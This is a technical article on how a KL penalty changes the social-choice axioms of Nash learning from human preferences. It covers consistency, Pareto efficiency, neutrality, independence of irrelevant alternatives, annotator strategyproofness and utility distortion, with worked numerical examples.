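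The agreement would survive if the merged reference were instead proportional to μ₁(y)^λ μ₂(y)^(1−λ), the weighted geometric mean of the two groups' references. This follows from averaging the two groups' equilibrium equations. In this example, this reference gives a and b equal probabilities.

λ must also be the same for every pair of responses. Pooled data can easily violate this condition if the groups compare different pairs. Take the earlier example, where both groups choose c a quarter of the time, and suppose the first group supplies all the comparisons of b with c, while the groups contribute equally to the other pairs. The equilibrium of the pooled matrix then gives c a probability of 0.32 rather than 0.25. Uneven sampling can also change a maximal lottery, so this problem would remain without the penalty.

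### What does the characterization theorem imply?

In *Econometrica* in 2016, Brandl and colleagues first proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that only the maximal lottery satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. The theorem covers only rules that meet certain background conditions. The regularized equilibrium breaks two of the 2016 conditions but meets all of those in the 2026 revision. Since it satisfies population consistency and is a different rule from the maximal lottery, the revised theorem implies that it fails composition consistency.

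| Background condition in 2016 | Revision in 2026 | Regularized equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The rule depends only on the share of voters with each ranking. | Voters are counted individually, but copying the whole electorate must not change the result. | Meets both if margins are averaged. |
| With two alternatives and a unanimous electorate, the preferred one gets probability 1. | With two alternatives and one voter, the rule must not choose only the one the voter rejects. | Fails the first and meets the second. |
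| Probabilities are rational numbers. | Probabilities can be any real numbers. | Usually fails the first and meets the second. |
| Electorates with several chosen lotteries are negligible: one with a single lottery is always arbitrarily close. | Whenever there are several, adding some single voter leaves only one. | Meets both, since it always chooses one policy. |
| Small changes in the electorate cannot make the chosen lotteries jump, except at ties. | A weaker form of continuity suffices. | Meets both. |

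In both versions the chosen lotteries must form a convex set, which is always true of a rule that chooses only one lottery. The rule must also cover every finite list drawn from an infinite supply of alternatives. There are infinitely many strings of text, so a developer could meet this condition by specifying a reference policy for every finite list of strings.

Unanimity fails only slightly. In the last section's example with τ = 0.1, the preferred response would get 99.3 per cent of the probability against its only rival. Brandl and colleagues say in a footnote that their results still hold under a weaker condition, which the regularized equilibrium meets because it never gives any response probability 1. The 2026 revision solves the remaining problem of irrational probabilities.

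The revised theorem therefore implies that composition consistency fails for any choice of references that doesn't depend on the annotators' preferences. Removing duplicates from the reference policy or reweighting them can't restore the axiom.

The theorem doesn't show how large the failure is, or whether it affects a component's total probability or only the split inside it. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows their first choice, also satisfies population consistency. It preserves a component's total probability but fails the requirement on the split. The calculation in the last section shows that the regularized equilibrium fails on both the total and the split.

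That calculation also works for a fixed, finite set of possible responses, where the theorem can fail. Brandl and Brandt report that, for any finite universe of at least five alternatives, some rule satisfies both axioms but sometimes chooses lotteries that aren't maximal. They add that such lotteries must still be approximately maximal.

Other changes to the game break population consistency instead. Brandl and colleagues give the example of cubing every margin before finding the maximal lottery. This preserves composition consistency but not population consistency, because averaging two groups' margins and then cubing them isn't the same as cubing first and then averaging.

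The flattened payoff discussed earlier, which counts every majority win as 1/2, has the same problem. Suppose that in one group of ten, four people rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and four rank c, a, b. In another group of ten, three rank b, a, c, four rank a, c, b and three rank c, b, a. Each group's majority preferences form a cycle, so with a uniform μ and the flattened payoff, each response gets probability 1/3 in both groups. But in the merged group, a beats b by 12 votes to 8 and c by 11 to 9, and at τ = 0.1, a gets probability 0.99. Combining flattening with the penalty therefore violates population consistency as well as composition consistency.

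## Do unanimity, equal treatment of responses and independence of irrelevant alternatives survive?

Only the equal treatment of annotators survives in full. Unanimity fails because a response that everyone ranks below another keeps some probability. Equal treatment of responses fails because the reference policy favors some responses, and independence of irrelevant alternatives fails because adding a third response can change the odds between two others. Weaker forms of these axioms hold, and published claims that regularization helps probably rely on similar forms.

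### Korkmaz's results

Ezgi Korkmaz studies the question in *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*, an ICML 2026 spotlight paper. The conference page lists it under an earlier title, *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*. According to the abstract, work connecting social choice to RLHF had ignored regularization, although essentially all practical algorithms use it. Korkmaz claims to prove that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while Borda's rule still fails key axioms when regularized. Korkmaz therefore favors algorithms that correspond to the von Neumann winner over standard RLHF.

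The abstract doesn't name the axioms. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* lists four, given in the first section, but doesn't define them. It describes the Pareto property only as "a regularized form of Pareto optimality" and adds that all four guarantees depend on the regularizer. The results below follow from the equilibrium equation. An abstract and a second-hand list aren't enough to establish the exact theorems, so any match with Korkmaz's definitions is a guess.

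### Unanimity

Pareto efficiency requires giving probability 0 to any response that everyone ranks below another. The regularized equilibrium gives every response positive probability, so it fails this requirement.

The failure can be large. Suppose there are two responses, every annotator prefers a to b, and μ(a) = 0.01. The margin is 1/2, the largest possible. At τ = 0.2 it adds 2.5 to a's log-odds, which start at about −4.6, so the trained policy still gives b, the response nobody prefers, 89 per cent of the time.

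| Probability of a when everyone prefers a to b | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(a) = 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.924 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |
| μ(a) = 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.575 | 0.943 | above 0.999 |
| μ(a) = 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.996 |
| μ(a) = 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.129 | 0.957 |

With two responses, a unanimous preference for response a multiplies its odds under the reference policy by exp(1/(2τ)), which is about 12 at τ = 0.2 and 148 at τ = 0.1. If the reference odds against a are longer than that, a remains the less likely response even though every annotator prefers it.

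This ceiling exists because the usual payoff is bounded. The log-odds payoff that Ye and colleagues study grows without limit as the majority approaches 100 per cent. Suppose 99 per cent of annotators prefer a, and μ(a) is again 0.01. For close votes, the log-odds are about four times the margin, so a fair comparison pairs τ = 0.2 under the usual payoff with τ = 0.8 under the log-odds payoff. The probability of a is then 10 per cent under the usual payoff and 76 per cent under the log-odds payoff.

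A weaker form of the axiom does hold. Suppose every annotator ranks y above z. Anyone who prefers z to some third response must also prefer y to it, since each ranking is consistent. So y does at least as well as z against every third response, and it beats z itself by 1/2. Together these facts give

(Mπ)(y) − (Mπ)(z) ≥ (π(y) + π(z))/2,

and the equilibrium equation turns this into

log(π(y)/π(z)) ≥ log(μ(y)/μ(z)) + (π(y) + π(z))/(2τ).

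The odds of y against z therefore exceed their reference odds for every μ and every τ. If μ is uniform, y is always more likely than z.

The guaranteed gain depends on how often the policy gives the two responses, and it is close to zero if both are rare. That is why, in the earlier example of an answer that the policy gives 5 per cent of the time, a unanimous preference between its two phrasings moved the split only from 50–50 to 56–44.

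The guarantee also concerns odds, so the probability of z can still rise. Suppose everyone ranks three responses y, z, x, in that order, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. At τ = 0.2, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.16, 0.38 and 0.46. The odds of y against z rise from 0.11 to 0.43, as the inequality requires. But the probability of z also quadruples, because everyone prefers z to x, and z remains more than twice as likely as y even though everyone prefers y to z.

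Another weaker form compares whole policies. If every annotator would on average prefer the responses of some policy q to those of π, then q beats π, and the formula for policies implies that q must be further than π from the starting model μ. In the two-response example at τ = 0.2, always answering a would beat the equilibrium by 0.445, but its divergence from μ is 4.6, against 0.17 for the equilibrium. Either version could be the "regularized form" that Korkmaz proves.

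Regularized RLHF also satisfies the version of unanimity about odds. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that ranking responses by Borda's rule is Pareto efficient. So if everyone prefers y to z, an unrestricted reward model gives y the higher reward, and the RLHF policy raises y's odds against z. This property alone therefore can't explain why Korkmaz favours Nash learning over RLHF.

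The proof assumes that annotators have consistent rankings, which a learned preference model may not reproduce. In Brandt's matrix from the first section, a always beats b, yet the maximal lottery gives b twice the probability of a. The regularized equilibrium with a uniform μ approaches that lottery as τ falls, so it fails even the weaker form when τ is small enough. This failure comes from the matrix rather than the penalty.

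### Equal treatment of responses

Neutrality requires two responses to swap probabilities when annotators swap them in every ranking. It holds only when μ is uniform. If annotators tie on every pair, the equilibrium is μ, but a neutral rule would give every response the same probability. If μ is uniform, it drops out of the equilibrium equation, and only the margins distinguish the responses.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", μ gives "yes" 90 per cent of the time, and τ is 0.1. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer "yes", the equilibrium gives "yes" 96 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent prefer "no", it gives "no" only 23 per cent of the time.

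The head start has an exact size. Define new margins by

M′(y, z) = M(y, z) + τ log(μ(y)/μ(z)).

The penalized game has the same equilibrium with margins M′ and a uniform reference as it does with margins M and reference μ, because the added terms in M′ multiply each response's weight by μ(y). The reference policy therefore acts like a fixed addition to every margin. In the yes-or-no example, it adds 0.22 to the margin of yes over no, as if 22 in every 100 annotators had switched from no to yes.

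With two responses, the one less likely under the reference policy needs a supermajority to become as likely as the other. The share of annotators who must prefer it is 1/2 plus τ times the log of the reference odds against it.

| Reference odds against the response | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 94% | 72% | 61% | 52% |
| 99 to 1 | impossible | 96% | 73% | 55% |
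| 999 to 1 | impossible | impossible | 85% | 57% |

The KL penalty favors responses the starting model already tends to give, much as supermajority rules in political constitutions favor the status quo. But the majority needed to overcome the penalty varies with each pair of responses, and nobody chose it with that pair in mind.

Full neutrality would be a poor goal for a language model. Election candidates have to qualify for the ballot, whereas most strings of text are gibberish. Suppose that, of the 27²⁰ strings of twenty letters and spaces, one is a sensible answer that every annotator prefers to all the rest, and the rest tie with each other. With a uniform reference, the log-odds of the sensible answer are 1/(2τ) − 65.9. At τ = 0.008, the value in the main experiments of Munos and colleagues, the policy would give that answer about 3 per cent of the time. For a text of a thousand characters,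 τ would have to be below about 0.00015 before the sensible answer became more likely than all the other strings combined. A KL penalty is useful for language models largely because the reference μ already excludes nonsense.

That justifies giving sensible text a higher reference probability than gibberish, but not giving yes a higher one than no when both are sensible answers. The same μ sets both. A developer who wants neutrality between two answers could give them equal reference probabilities. Equal treatment would also require symmetry towards the other responses. If the reference favours responses that one of the two answers happens to beat, that answer gains an advantage through its average margin.

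### Equal treatment of annotators

Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if exchanging two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged. The regularized equilibrium depends on annotators only through the averages in M, so it is anonymous for every μ and τ. (If one annotator judges far more pairs than another, the data may give that person more weight, but this happens with or without a penalty.)

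Even when anonymity holds, annotators can have unequal chances of getting the answer they want. When they split evenly between yes and no, the policy keeps the starting model's 90 per cent probability of yes. The yes supporters get their answer far more often because they agree with the starting model.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has several versions for lotteries. The strictest requires the odds between two responses to stay the same whatever other responses are on the list. Both the maximal lottery and the regularized equilibrium fail this version.

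The five annotators from the Condorcet section provide a counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Three rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Let μ be uniform and τ about 0.433. When only a and b are available, a's margin of 0.1 gives it odds of exp(0.1/0.433), or 1.26, against b. Adding c makes a and b equally likely, even though no annotator has changed how they rank a against b.

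An exact formula shows what c contributes. Assume that shortening the list leaves μ(a)/μ(b) alone. When other responses are available, the equilibrium equation gives a log-odds gain of [(Mπ)(a) − (Mπ)(b)]/τ, and the direct contest between a and b supplies M(a, b)(π(a) + π(b))/τ of it. With only a and b available, the gain would be M(a, b)/τ. Subtracting, the presence of the other responses changes the log-odds of a against b by

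(1/τ) Σ π(x) [M(a, x) + M(x, b) + M(b, a)], summing over all other responses x.

The bracket adds up the margins around a loop from a to x to b and back to a. When margins are differences of scores, the bracket is zero and the odds don't depend on other responses. The log-odds payoff produces such margins under the Bradley–Terry model. In the five-annotator example, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.5 and c has a probability of 0.2, so the log-odds change by −0.1/0.433, which exactly cancels a's advantage.

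For annotators with consistent rankings, the bracket lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Each annotator agrees with one or two of the three comparisons in a loop, so the three preference shares sum to between 1 and 2, and subtracting 3/2 gives that range. If c is the only other response, it can therefore change the log-odds by at most π(c)/(2τ).

Under this bound, responses that the starting model almost never produces have little effect on the log-odds of a against b. The bounds in the second section imply that π(c) is at most μ(c) exp(1/τ). If μ(c) is one in a billion and τ is 0.1, c can change those log-odds by at most about 0.0001. The maximal lottery has no such limit. In the budget example, listing C cuts A's probability from 1 to 1/6, however rarely a language model would write C.

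Lowering τ doesn't generally restore independence. Suppose a beats b by 0.2, a beats c by 0.1 and b beats c by 0.1. If b and c are the only responses and τ is 0.01, b is about 22,000 times more likely than c. Adding a makes c about 22,000 times more likely than b. Users would hardly notice, because a now has almost all the probability and both b and c are very rare. But anyone who read the policy's probabilities as the annotators' ranking would put c above b, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer b to c.

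Arrow's own version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes, keeps the list of responses fixed and changes the rankings. If we count the likelier response as the one the group prefers, the equilibrium fails this version too. At τ = 1 in the five-annotator example, b leads a by 0.372 to 0.359. If the two annotators who rank b, c, a switch to b, a, c, then a leads b by 0.398 to 0.369, even though every annotator still ranks a and b in the same order.

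### A version of independence that holds

Brandl and Brandt apply the axiom to comparisons between lotteries, and their version survives the penalty. Say that the group prefers policy p to policy q if p wins the penalized game against q, which means that

Σ p(y) M(y, z) q(z) > τ [KL(p‖μ) − KL(q‖μ)], summing over all y and z.

If p and q use only a and b, the left side includes no comparison involving c. The right side depends on μ but not on the annotators. Removing c from the list and rescaling μ to sum to 1 changes both divergences by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. How the group compares two such policies therefore depends only on M(a, b), τ and the reference odds of a against b.

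In the five-annotator example with a uniform μ, always answering a beats always answering b by 0.1 at every τ, with or without c. Adding c still changes the equilibrium odds because the equilibrium policy must not lose to any other policy, including those that use c. This version of the axiom restricts how the group compares two policies, but not which policy it chooses.

By Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies independence and unanimity and produces a complete and transitive group preference for every set of rankings. The penalized game avoids this result because its group preference need not be transitive. In the colour example with a uniform μ, always answering red beats always answering blue, which beats always answering green, which beats always answering red.

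The final choice is independent in one sense. If a developer rules out only other policies, the equilibrium stays the same, since no remaining policy can beat it. But removing a response always rules out the equilibrium, which gives every response some probability. The maximal lottery leaves some responses unused, such as D in the budget example, and removing those does not change it. In the penalized game at τ = 0.1 with a uniform μ, by contrast, removing D raises the odds of A against C from 1.04 to 1.06 and lowers those of A against B from 2.32 to 2.26.

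Korkmaz's theorem may well concern comparisons between policies, because this version distinguishes Nash learning from regularized RLHF. In the five-annotator example, RLHF gives b a higher reward than a while c is on the list, since b has the higher Borda score. Always answering b then scores better than always answering a under the RLHF objective with a uniform μ. Removing c reverses this order. Regularization can't prevent the reversal, because the two policies have equal KL penalties and the reward has changed.

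Other axioms on the list of four separate the methods less clearly. Regularized RLHF satisfies the odds version of Pareto efficiency, and it is population consistent if every pair is compared equally often. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) lists Condorcet consistency among the axioms that RLHF's reward step fails, but the regularized equilibrium also fails it in its exact form.

This reading would explain why regularized Borda does worse, but not why regularization improves the von Neumann winner, which already satisfies the same version of independence without a penalty. The improvement can't come from ordinary Pareto efficiency or neutrality either, because the unregularized von Neumann winner satisfies both and the penalty breaks both. Of the four properties attributed to Korkmaz, approximate strategyproofness is the most likely source of a real gain.

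## Does the penalty make the outcome more stable and harder to manipulate?

The penalty makes the outcome more stable and harder to manipulate, and both effects increase with τ. With the penalty, one annotator out of n can move the equilibrium by at most 1/(nτ), whereas one vote can completely change a maximal lottery. This protection disappears when τ is small enough that the equilibrium follows one-vote majorities, as the maximal lottery does.

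### When one vote changes everything

Suppose 501 of 1,001 annotators prefer a to b. The maximal lottery always chooses a, but if one of the 501 switches to b, it always chooses b. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* uses a similar two-response game to show that an arbitrarily small change in the margins can completely reverse the outcome. In the penalized game with a uniform μ and τ = 0.01, the same switch lowers the probability of a only from 0.512 to 0.488.

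Changes in the mix of annotators can have the same effect. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. All the margins are 0.3. If 49 per cent of users speak English, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 0.495 each. If 51 per cent do, it always chooses model 1. With the KL penalty, a uniform μ and τ = 0.01, the same change raises model 1's probability from about 0.55 to 0.65.

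Khalaf and colleagues propose a different remedy, the robust lottery, which maximizes the worst-case margin over a range of plausible populations. They test it on votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. When they group the votes by language, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divides it among four models. The robust lottery hedges between groups of users, whereas the KL penalty gets its stability from the starting model, which may suit none of those groups.

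### The stability bound

Let π be the equilibrium for margins M, and π′ the equilibrium for margins M′, with the same μ and τ. The calculation that proved uniqueness works here too, except that the two policies now face different margins. The left side is again KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π). On the right, Mπ − M′π′ splits into M(π − π′), which again contributes nothing, and (M − M′)π′. This leaves

KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π) = (1/τ) Σ [π(y) − π′(y)] ((M − M′)π′)(y), summing over y.

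Write ‖π − π′‖₁ for the sum of the absolute differences |π(y) − π′(y)|, which is twice the amount of probability that moves. Pinsker's inequality, which expresses the strong convexity of KL, makes each divergence at least half the square of this distance. The left side is therefore at least ‖π − π′‖₁². The right side is at most ‖π − π′‖₁ times the largest absolute value of ((M − M′)π′)(y)/τ. Dividing by the distance gives

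‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ max |((M − M′)π′)(y)|/τ, taking the maximum over y.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* proves a bound of this form for any strongly convex penalty that is smooth up to the edge of the set of policies. KL isn't smooth at the edge, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The derivation above still works for KL because the regularized equilibrium gives every response positive probability.

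Now suppose each of n annotators compares every pair. Each contributes 1/(2n) or −1/(2n) to a margin, so one annotator can change any margin by at most 1/n, and

‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ 1/(nτ).

With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1, so one annotator can move at most 5 percentage points of probability. With only two responses, the actual maximum is 2.5 points.

A group of k annotators can move the outcome by at most k/(nτ). For 20 annotators out of 1,000 at τ = 0.01, this bound is 2, which is the largest possible distance between two policies, so it doesn't limit the change. The actual effect can also be large. Twenty annotators, or one person with 20 accounts, could turn a 49–51 minority for a into a 51–49 majority. With the same τ and a uniform μ, this would raise the probability of a from 27 to 73 per cent.

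Real annotators compare only a small fraction of the pairs. If five people judge a pair, one of them can change its margin by 0.2. With only two responses and τ = 0.01, that changes the log-odds by 20, enough to reverse almost any outcome. A neural preference model may reduce this influence by learning from similar pairs, or extend it to pairs that the annotator never saw. The 1/n bound does not apply in either case.

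The penalty also gives influence to whoever shapes the reference policy. With two responses and 1,000 annotators, doubling a response's reference odds has the same effect as getting about seven annotators to switch to it when τ = 0.01, or about 69 when τ = 0.1. A stronger penalty therefore makes the annotators' reports harder to exploit but makes the fine-tuning data a more attractive target.

### How much can an annotator gain by lying?

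*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method ε-strategyproof if a labeler can gain at most ε by misreporting, whatever data the other labelers supply. The definition applies to the preferences a labeler reports, not to individual answers flipped after sampling.

The stability bound gives a guarantee of this kind. If an annotator values each response between 0 and 1, moving probability from one response to another raises the average value by at most the amount moved, so the bound implies that no annotator can gain more than 1/(2nτ) by lying. With 1,000 annotators and τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05, or 5 per cent of the difference in value between the best and worst possible responses. This may be the kind of approximate strategyproofness that Korkmaz proves.

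The maximal lottery has no comparable limit. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) assume that a voter prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the better outcome. They cite an earlier finding that, by this standard, some voter can gain by lying under the maximal lottery in most elections where every candidate loses to at least one other.

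In their example, two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If one of the voters who rank b, c, a reports c, a, b instead, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. By misreporting, that voter moves 0.4 of the probability from a, their last choice, to c, their second.

The table shows how the incentive to lie changes in the penalized game with the same voters and a uniform μ. The last two columns give the liar's gain, which is the chance that a response drawn after the lie is better than one drawn from the honest outcome, minus the chance that it is worse.

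| Rule | Honest probabilities of a, b, c | Gain from reporting c, a, b | Gain from reporting c, b, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| τ = 0.05 | 0.52, 0.32, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.44, 0.39, 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.37, 0.40, 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

At τ = 0.1, the original lie leaves the voter worse off because it lowers the probability of their favourite, b, too much. A milder lie that only swaps b and c still helps slightly. At τ = 0.2, none of the five possible lies helps this voter.

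When the penalty is heavy and μ is uniform, each annotator's report raises or lowers each response's probability roughly in proportion to that response's position in the reported ranking. So, for any fixed number of annotators and responses, an annotator who judges lotteries by pairwise comparison does best by reporting their true ranking once τ is large enough.

But the penalty can also create an incentive to lie where the maximal lottery has none. Brandt and colleagues note that nobody can gain by lying if the honest maximal lottery puts all its probability on one response. It does so for the five annotators from the Condorcet section, three of whom rank a, b, c and two b, c, a. With the penalty, at τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ, the probabilities of a, b and c change from 0.643, 0.306 and 0.051 to 0.611, 0.297 and 0.092 if one of those two reports c, b, a instead. Most of c's gain comes from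 a, the liar's last choice, and the liar gains about 0.02 by the measure in the table.

Brandt and colleagues also prove that, with at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters no smaller than five, every Condorcet-consistent rule gives some voter a reason to lie in some election. For almost all electorate sizes, the same is true of every rule that treats voters equally, treats alternatives equally and is efficient, meaning that no other lottery would please some voter more without pleasing another less. The penalized game can avoid both results because its equilibrium is neither Condorcet consistent nor efficient. The features that make it fail those axioms also reduce the benefit of lying.

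### Can a policy be stable and close to the maximal lottery?

The distance between two policies is at most 2, so the one-annotator bound is useful only when τ is above 1/(2n), the margin of a one-vote majority. At τ = 1/(2n), with two responses and a uniform μ, the response with a one-vote majority gets 73 per cent of the probability. The maximal lottery gives that response 100 per cent. To get nearly the same result, τ must be several times smaller, and then a single vote can reverse the outcome.

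When majorities are wider, the policy can limit each annotator's influence and still almost always choose the option the majority prefers. With 100,000 annotators and τ = 0.001, no annotator can move the policy by more than 0.01. If 51 per cent prefer a to b and μ is uniform, a still gets more than 99.99 per cent of the probability. A developer can therefore lower τ as the number of annotators, n, grows, provided τ stays well above 1/n and well below the margins that matter. The protection against near-clones described earlier has a similar limit.

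### How much average utility can the equilibrium lose?

A stable outcome can still serve people badly. Comparisons show which of two responses someone prefers but not how strongly, so a method that uses only comparisons may choose a response that many people slightly prefer, even if a few people strongly prefer the other.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and the goal is high average utility across users. A user prefers y to z with probability logistic(β[u(y) − u(z)]), where u is that user's utility and β determines how reliably choices follow it. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers with unlimited data.

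Their central quantity is

D = (β/2)(1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D for every number of responses. To prove this, they construct a population in which a small minority values only one special response, and everyone else gets a tiny utility from each of the others. They balance the groups so that every pair of responses ties. The special response has D times the average utility of any other, but the data contain nothing to identify it.

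Nash learning matches this limit. The proof relies on the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at zero and flattens for large differences in utility. If U is average utility, then

M(y, z) ≤ (β/4)[U(y) − U(z)/D].

If a policy π doesn't lose to a rival q, averaging over y drawn from π and z drawn from q shows that U(π) is at least U(q)/D. The formula for policies in the second section shows that the regularized equilibrium never loses to a policy that is no further from μ than it is. So, for any μ and τ, the equilibrium gets at least 1/D of the average utility of the best policy that is no further from μ in KL divergence. Gölz and colleagues reach the same guarantee by putting a hard limit, or budget, on both players' divergence. If users choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and D about 2.34, so the equilibrium gets at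 least about 43 per cent of that best policy's average utility.

| Method | Distortion with no KL budget | Distortion with a KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 for large β | at least exponential in β |

RLHF does so badly with a budget because the comparison data may come from a different distribution than the reference policy. In one example, most comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy almost never gives. Most users like c best, get a little utility from a, and get none from b, but a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b wins against c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. The budget allows almost no movement towards c but lets RLHF replace a with b, which has exponentially lower average utility. If the two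 responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy, and the gap may be much smaller then.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The guarantee for the penalized game compares the policy only with others that are no further from μ, so it doesn't measure the utility lost by staying close to μ. Suppose every user gets utility 1 from a and 0 from b, β is 4.6, and μ(a) = 0.01. At τ = 0.2, the equilibrium gives a only about 10 per cent of the time. No policy within the same distance does better, so the ratio is 1, the best possible value. Always answering a would give users nearly ten times as much utility.

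Gölz and colleagues recognize this problem and define distortion with a fixed divergence budget. If each method's own divergence set the benchmark, a method that always returned the reference policy would score perfectly. With a penalty, however, the developer fixes τ rather than the budget, which is whatever divergence results.

The exploitability bound gives a guarantee against responses outside that distance. A response y can't beat the equilibrium by more than τ log(1/μ(y)), and putting this into the inequality for M gives

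U(π) ≥ U(y)/D − (4τ/β) log(1/μ(y)).

If β is 4.6, τ is 0.01 and μ gives the best response one time in a thousand, the extra loss is at most 0.06. In the example with τ = 0.2, the inequality allows an extra loss of up to 0.8, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Average utility can also be high when one group is badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to subgroups. They test this with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, Nash learning's distortion averages 1.28, meaning the best single policy for that group would give it 28 per cent more utility.

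Their own method lowers the figure to 1.08 by giving different policies to different groups, all within the same KL distance of the reference. With enough data, it guarantees a distortion of at most D in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, Brodkey and colleagues show that no method can improve on D.

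## How strong is the penalty in practice, and what have experiments shown?

Two published algorithms for Nash learning use penalty strengths of τ = 0.008 and τ = 0.0025. At these strengths, annotators can easily overrule the starting model on which answer to give, but they have much less influence over any exact string of text. Experiments suggest that some penalty improves the trained model, though they mostly measure quality rather than whether the axioms hold.

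### Values in use

Munos and colleagues trained a model to summarize text with τ = 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005, and chose 0.008 for all the Nash learning runs they compared. Their RLHF baseline used 0.05, but RLHF weighs the penalty against a reward, while Nash learning weighs it against the probability of winning. Differences in reward are log-odds, which in close contests are about four times the amount by which the win probability exceeds one half, so 0.05 corresponds to roughly 0.0125 on the scale used here.

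Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), define the penalized game in the same way, so their τ needs no conversion. They searched over a second parameter, η, which limits how far the policy moves in each round, and chose 0.0075. They set τ to a third of that, 0.0025.

The effective penalty is harder to determine for a more recent algorithm, *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which adds a penalty with weight λ to the training loss of SPPO, a method that plays the unpenalized game. With the usual KL penalty, *RSPO* uses λ = 0.5 for two of its three base models and 0.1 for the third. These weights can't be compared directly with 0.008, because the loss also multiplies each win rate by a step size, again called η. Solving for the point where training settles gives τ = λ/(2η), or λ/η if the code estimates the divergence by the average squared log-ratio,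 as the paper's appendix suggests. The paper takes η from SPPO's default settings. If that were 100, for example, λ = 0.5 would mean a τ of 0.0025 or 0.005.

The table shows the effect of different values of τ. The last two columns assume only two answers and give the longest reference odds that a majority can overcome, which are exp(M/τ) to 1.

| τ | Use | Ceiling on the change in log-odds, 1/τ | Odds a 60–40 majority can overcome | Odds a 51–49 majority can overcome |
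|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | tried by Munos and colleagues | 50 | 150 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.01 | tried by Munos and colleagues | 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.008 | chosen by Munos and colleagues | 125 | 270,000 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.005 | tried by Munos and colleagues | 200 | 490 million to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.0025 | chosen by Zhang and colleagues | 400 | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 55 to 1 |

A 60–40 majority wins at any of these strengths unless the starting model almost never gives the answer that majority prefers. A 51–49 majority often loses, and at τ = 0.008 it loses whenever the starting model favors the other answer by more than 3.5 to 1, which must be common.

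### Exact strings and whole answers

The ceiling in the third column comes from dividing the equilibrium equation for one response y by the equation for another response z:

log(π(y)/π(z)) − log(μ(y)/μ(z)) = [(Mπ)(y) − (Mπ)(z)]/τ ≤ 1/τ.

The inequality holds because every average margin lies between −1/2 and 1/2. At τ = 0.01, the odds between two responses can therefore change by at most a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or 100 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The change approaches this limit only if the policy puts almost all its probability on a third response that always loses to y and always beats z. As y's probability approaches 1, its average margin falls to zero and it can gain at most 1/(2τ), or 50 nats, on z.

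Even a factor of e¹⁰⁰ may not make a long response likely, because a language model gives any particular one a minute probability. Suppose a response has 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and each lowers its log-probability by 1 nat on average, for a total of −200. Even if every annotator prefers this exact text to every alternative, its probability at τ = 0.01 is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, so in practice no user will see it. If the alternatives all tie with one another, τ must fall to 0.0025 before this response gets half the probability. If it beats each alternative by only 60–40, τ must fall to 0.0005, a fifth of the smallest value in the table.

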